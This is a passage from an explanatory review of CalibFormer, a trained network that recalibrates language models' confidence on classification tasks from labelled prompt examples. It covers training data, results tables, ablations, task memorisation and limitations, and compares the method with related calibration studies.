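The sum starts at the sixth position because the record is very short before then. With so little evidence, the network could lower its loss most easily by memorising how well models usually do on the training tasks. Dhar and colleagues found that when the sum included the earlier positions, the network learned shortcuts of this kind, which worked poorly elsewhere.

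The confidence $\hat c$ concerns only the model's chosen label. To adjust the other probabilities too, the researchers look for the temperature that produces this confidence:

$$\max_j\ \mathrm{softmax}(z/T)_j = \hat c.$$

In the example, suppose CalibFormer outputs 0.70 for the new message. A binary search finds a temperature of 1.59, which changes the three probabilities from 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 to 0.70, 0.18 and 0.12. The paper multiplies the logits by $T$ instead of dividing them, so its $T$ is the reciprocal of this temperature.

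If CalibFormer gives a two-class answer a 30% chance of being right, no temperature can lower the confidence that far, and the temperature search stops at a confidence of about 0.5.

### Training on real and altered records

The training data came from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b. The ten tasks had 2 to 70 classes each and included sentiment, news topics, emotions, toxic chat and logical entailment. For each pair of model and task, the researchers recorded 5,000 sequences, each with 20 examples and one query. Half the sequences used random examples, and half used examples similar to the query. The researchers chose the final version of CalibFormer by its results on four other datasets, none of which were test tasks.

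The three models were overconfident in similar ways, so the researchers also altered the records to show CalibFormer other kinds of behaviour. In both alterations, the range of temperatures depends on the average confidence $\bar c$ in the sequence.

**Altered confidence.** They divide all logits in a sequence by one random temperature between 1 and

$$T_{\max} = 1 + \max\bigl(0,\ \tanh(\beta(\bar c - 0.5))\bigr),$$

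where $\beta$ is 4, or 5 if $\bar c$ is at least 0.95. For an average confidence of 0.9, the upper limit is 1.92. These temperatures can only lower confidence, so they imitate models that are less sure of themselves.

**Altered labels.** The model's predictions stay the same, but new "correct" labels are drawn from its probabilities at some temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model is calibrated by construction. With probability $\bar c/2$, the temperature stays close to 1, which teaches CalibFormer to leave well-calibrated confidence unchanged. Otherwise, the temperature is at least 2, with an upper limit of at least 3.5, which makes the model look badly overconfident. At a temperature of 3, for example, a model that is 90% sure of one of two labels would be right only 68% of the time.

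To check whether the training data covered enough kinds of behaviour, the researchers described each pair of model and task by its average confidence and accuracy at every position, then plotted all the pairs in two dimensions. Training data from two models and five tasks left gaps where some of the test tasks lay. Data from three models and ten tasks filled these gaps much better. A task with new content can therefore resemble the training tasks in how confidence and accuracy develop, so the calibrator can interpolate in some cases where it would otherwise have to extrapolate. The plot is only rough evidence, since reducing many dimensions to two can distort distances.

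### Results on new models and tasks

The test used four other models and eight other tasks: two on tool use, two on toxic or harmful text, and one each on spoken commands, medical exams, common sense and product reviews. Some of these were less new than others, because Qwen3.5 9B belongs to the same family as one of the training models and toxic chat was a training task.

The main baselines were two temperatures fitted separately to each prompt. One minimises NLL on the predictions the model makes as it reads the examples. The other is fitted on new predictions, where the model predicts each example from a random half of the remaining ones. The table gives average ECE in percent and shows the better of the two temperatures in each case.

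| Model | Uncalibrated, random examples | Prompt temperature | CalibFormer | Uncalibrated, similar examples | Prompt temperature | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 25.7 | 9.1 | 7.2 | 18.3 | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 20.9 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 18.0 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 10.2 | 7.3 | 4.9 | 8.3 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.2 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 10.2 | 6.6 | 4.0 |

CalibFormer had the lowest average for every model. For Gemini, the researchers tested only four tasks, with five to eight examples in the prompt. Each ECE comes from 200 to 300 queries, so few that even perfectly calibrated confidence would have an ECE of about two points or more. The true improvement over the prompt temperatures may therefore be proportionally larger than measured.

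Two other methods did much worse on Phi with random examples. Averaging the model's probabilities over five orderings of the examples gave an ECE of 21.4%, and correcting for the prompt's bias towards certain labels gave 27.8%, which is worse than no calibration.

### Where CalibFormer lost

For the three open models, CalibFormer had the lowest ECE, or shared it, in 41 of 48 combinations of model, task and way of choosing examples. These are the other seven:

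| Model and task | Examples | Uncalibrated | Prompt temperature | CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi, When2Call | random | 36.4 | 11.4 | 13.1 |
| Phi, When2Call | similar | 33.1 | 8.0 | 10.5 |
| Phi, WildGuard (harmful prompts) | random | 46.5 | 8.1 | 9.3 |
| Gemma, MedQA (medical exams) | random | 28.8 | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Qwen, Amazon reviews | random | 4.9 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| Qwen, Amazon reviews | similar | 4.3 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
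| Qwen, MedQA | similar | 4.4 | 6.3 | 5.6 |

In the first four rows, the model was extremely overconfident. Phi was right only 26% of the time on WildGuard with random examples. CalibFormer may have corrected too little because its training data included too few records with such extreme overconfidence, whereas a temperature fitted to the prompt is set by the examples there, however overconfident the model is on them.

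In the last three rows, Qwen was already well calibrated and both methods made its calibration worse. Dhar and colleagues write that such losses to the uncalibrated model are generally within the standard error, but the 2.0-point loss on Amazon reviews with similar examples exceeds it, since the standard deviations over ten runs imply a standard error of about 0.4. CalibFormer worsened calibration less than the prompt temperature did in all three cases.

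### No comparison with a pooled temperature

Neither the main text nor the appendix compares CalibFormer with a pooled temperature, so we can't compute the share of the gap it closes. The prompt temperatures are a different kind of baseline because they use only a handful of labels from the new task and nothing from the source tasks.

One temperature for all three training models and ten tasks would probably do badly. Uncalibrated ECE ranged from 4.3% for Qwen on Amazon reviews to 46.5% for Phi on WildGuard, and the same correction can't suit both. A stronger baseline would be to run the new model on the ten source tasks and fit one temperature for that model, like the pooled temperatures in the Thermometer tests. This would require the source data and more work than CalibFormer, but it might remove much of the error caused by differences between models.

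Another useful baseline would be a prompt temperature with a penalty that keeps it near the pooled temperature, as in trial-based calibration for speakers. The penalty would prevent the extreme temperatures that a few lucky examples can produce. Without these two baselines, we can't say how much of CalibFormer's advantage requires a trained network.

### What the network needs and what harms it

The researchers also changed or removed parts of the design. These figures are averages over the three open models, all eight tasks and prompts with 5 to 15 examples.

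| Version | ECE |
|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | 18.12% |
| CalibFormer | 5.41% |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) instead of a transformer | 5.45% |
| Only confidence and correctness as features | 5.47% |
| With shuffled input embeddings | 5.70% |
| No altered records in training | 5.72% |
| Logistic regression | 5.74% |
| Half the training data | 5.83% |
| Predicting a temperature instead of a confidence | 7.50% |
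| With input embeddings | 8.46% |

The logistic regression achieves 97% of CalibFormer's reduction in ECE with only seven weights and a constant. Its inputs are the two top probabilities for the query and the average of each of the five features over the examples, so it ignores the order of the examples. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the record and from learning on many tasks how to use it, and only a little comes from the transformer. The three extra features also add little overall, though they help more with short prompts and many classes.

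Predicting a temperature is harder, perhaps because the right temperature depends strongly on the starting confidence. With two classes, lowering a confidence of 0.90 to 0.75 takes a temperature of 2.0, but lowering 0.99 to 0.75 takes 4.2. A network that predicts confidence directly doesn't have to learn this relation. The temperature version is much closer to CalibFormer in Brier score, where it achieves 94% of CalibFormer's improvement.

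### Memorising the training tasks

Adding an embedding of each example's text hurt CalibFormer more than any other change, raising ECE from 5.41% to 8.46%. The embedding encodes what the text is about, so the network can learn to identify each training task and how often models are right on it. This lowers the training loss but doesn't help on unseen tasks, and it may make the network's estimates worse if the new text resembles a training task on which models did well.

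A second version supports this explanation. For each training sequence, the researchers shuffled the coordinates of all its embeddings in the same random order. Two similar examples still had similar embeddings, but the coordinates no longer identified the task. This removed 90% of the damage. The shuffled embeddings still didn't help, and Dhar and colleagues suspect that texts can be alike on the surface without being equally difficult for the model. (Their appendix lists the shuffled version among the worst, but the results show that it was the unshuffled one.)

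Work on small transformers suggests why a network might ignore the record in its input. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks to label handwritten characters. Each input included labelled examples of the same character, so the network could either copy the label from them or memorise which label went with which character. It first learned to copy. With much longer training, it gradually switched to memorising, even though copying already solved the task and the training loss was still falling.

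Singh and colleagues found that a penalty on large weights could preserve the copying strategy when they applied it to the layers that tend to store facts, but not when they applied it only to the attention layers, which compare positions in the input. Following this finding, CalibFormer's training applies the strongest penalty to the layers that tend to store facts and none to the attention layers.

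The embedding result is a reason for caution about calibrators that use embeddings, such as multi-domain temperature scaling and Thermometer, but it doesn't show that they fail. CalibFormer had only ten training tasks, while Thermometer had 56, and CalibFormer's embeddings came from a separate text model instead of the language model itself. Having more tasks makes each one harder to memorise and general patterns easier to find. Halving CalibFormer's training data also raised its ECE, even without embeddings.

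### Ranking carries over better than the level of confidence

Features of the model's behaviour alone don't guarantee calibration. Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, trained random forests to predict whether Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B answered questions correctly. They first used only the language model's internal features, then added four or five numbers summarising its output probabilities. They tested each forest on datasets it had not been trained on.

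The added features made the forest better at predicting which answers were right in 33 of 36 tests, but the same tables show that ECE rose in 30 of the 36. For example, when a forest trained on SQuAD was used on Llama's answers to TriviaQA, the features raised its accuracy from 64% to 72%, almost matching a forest trained on TriviaQA itself, but also raised its ECE from 0.08 to 0.15. Ha and Vo regard the ECE differences as negligible because all values are below 0.2, but an increase of 0.07 is larger than many of the gains that calibration papers report.

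A predictor that reads the text shows a similar pattern. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3 8B to predict whether a model's answer is right from the question, the answer and the model's name. They trained it on eight models' answers to MMLU questions. For two models it had never seen, its ECE on MMLU was 0.017 and 0.029, about as low as that of predictors trained on those models.

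On TriviaQA, the same predictor had an ECE of 0.105, compared with 0.023 for one trained on TriviaQA. But it separated right answers from wrong ones equally well, with an AUROC of 0.896 against 0.895, so the problem was its overall level of confidence. Recalibrating it on 5% of the TriviaQA data, about 700 answers, lowered ECE to 0.031.

*Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access* (2024) also suggests that transfer is easier between models than between datasets. Many of the same features predicted correctness for different models on one dataset, but the paper leaves transfer to other datasets for future work.

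CalibFormer's prompt includes labels from the new dataset that show which answers were right or wrong, so CalibFormer can use them to correct the overall level of confidence. Ha and Vo's forests had no such labels, and Xiao and colleagues repaired their predictor only after they had some.

### What a user has to provide

CalibFormer's main limitation is that it needs labelled examples. Its weights stay fixed, but its input always includes labels from the new task, so it doesn't solve the problem of the 21st hospital, which has no labels on its first morning. People who already put labelled examples in their prompts need no extra labelling. Those who use a model without examples would have to collect some, and they might prefer to label a few dozen and fit a temperature instead.

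The labels also have to be representative. Dhar and colleagues drew new examples for each query, so their ECE figures average over representative and unrepresentative samples. An application that reused the same ten examples would repeat any sampling error on every query. If the model happened to get all ten right, CalibFormer would set the model's confidence too high until someone changed the examples.

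CalibFormer needs label probabilities for the examples in the prompt as well as the query. An open model can provide these in one run if each label starts with a different token. Gemini doesn't return probabilities for text in the prompt, so a prompt with eight examples requires eight extra calls. Some services provide no probabilities. In a test with Phi, the researchers estimated them by sampling 20 labels per prediction, and CalibFormer was less affected by the noise than the prompt temperatures were. But sampling multiplies the computation further.

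The method is also limited to classification. Free-form answers have no short list of labels to compare, and to handle them the researchers would have to replace the record of right and wrong predictions with a graded measure of quality.

*Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (2024) describes a recalibrator that takes a few unlabeled examples from a new slice of data and predicts the precision of the model's answers above each confidence threshold. It was better at finding a threshold for a target precision, such as 90%, than a baseline that used the same examples with their labels. The recalibrator had learned from other slices how precision usually varies with the threshold, while the baseline had to estimate this from a few labeled answers.
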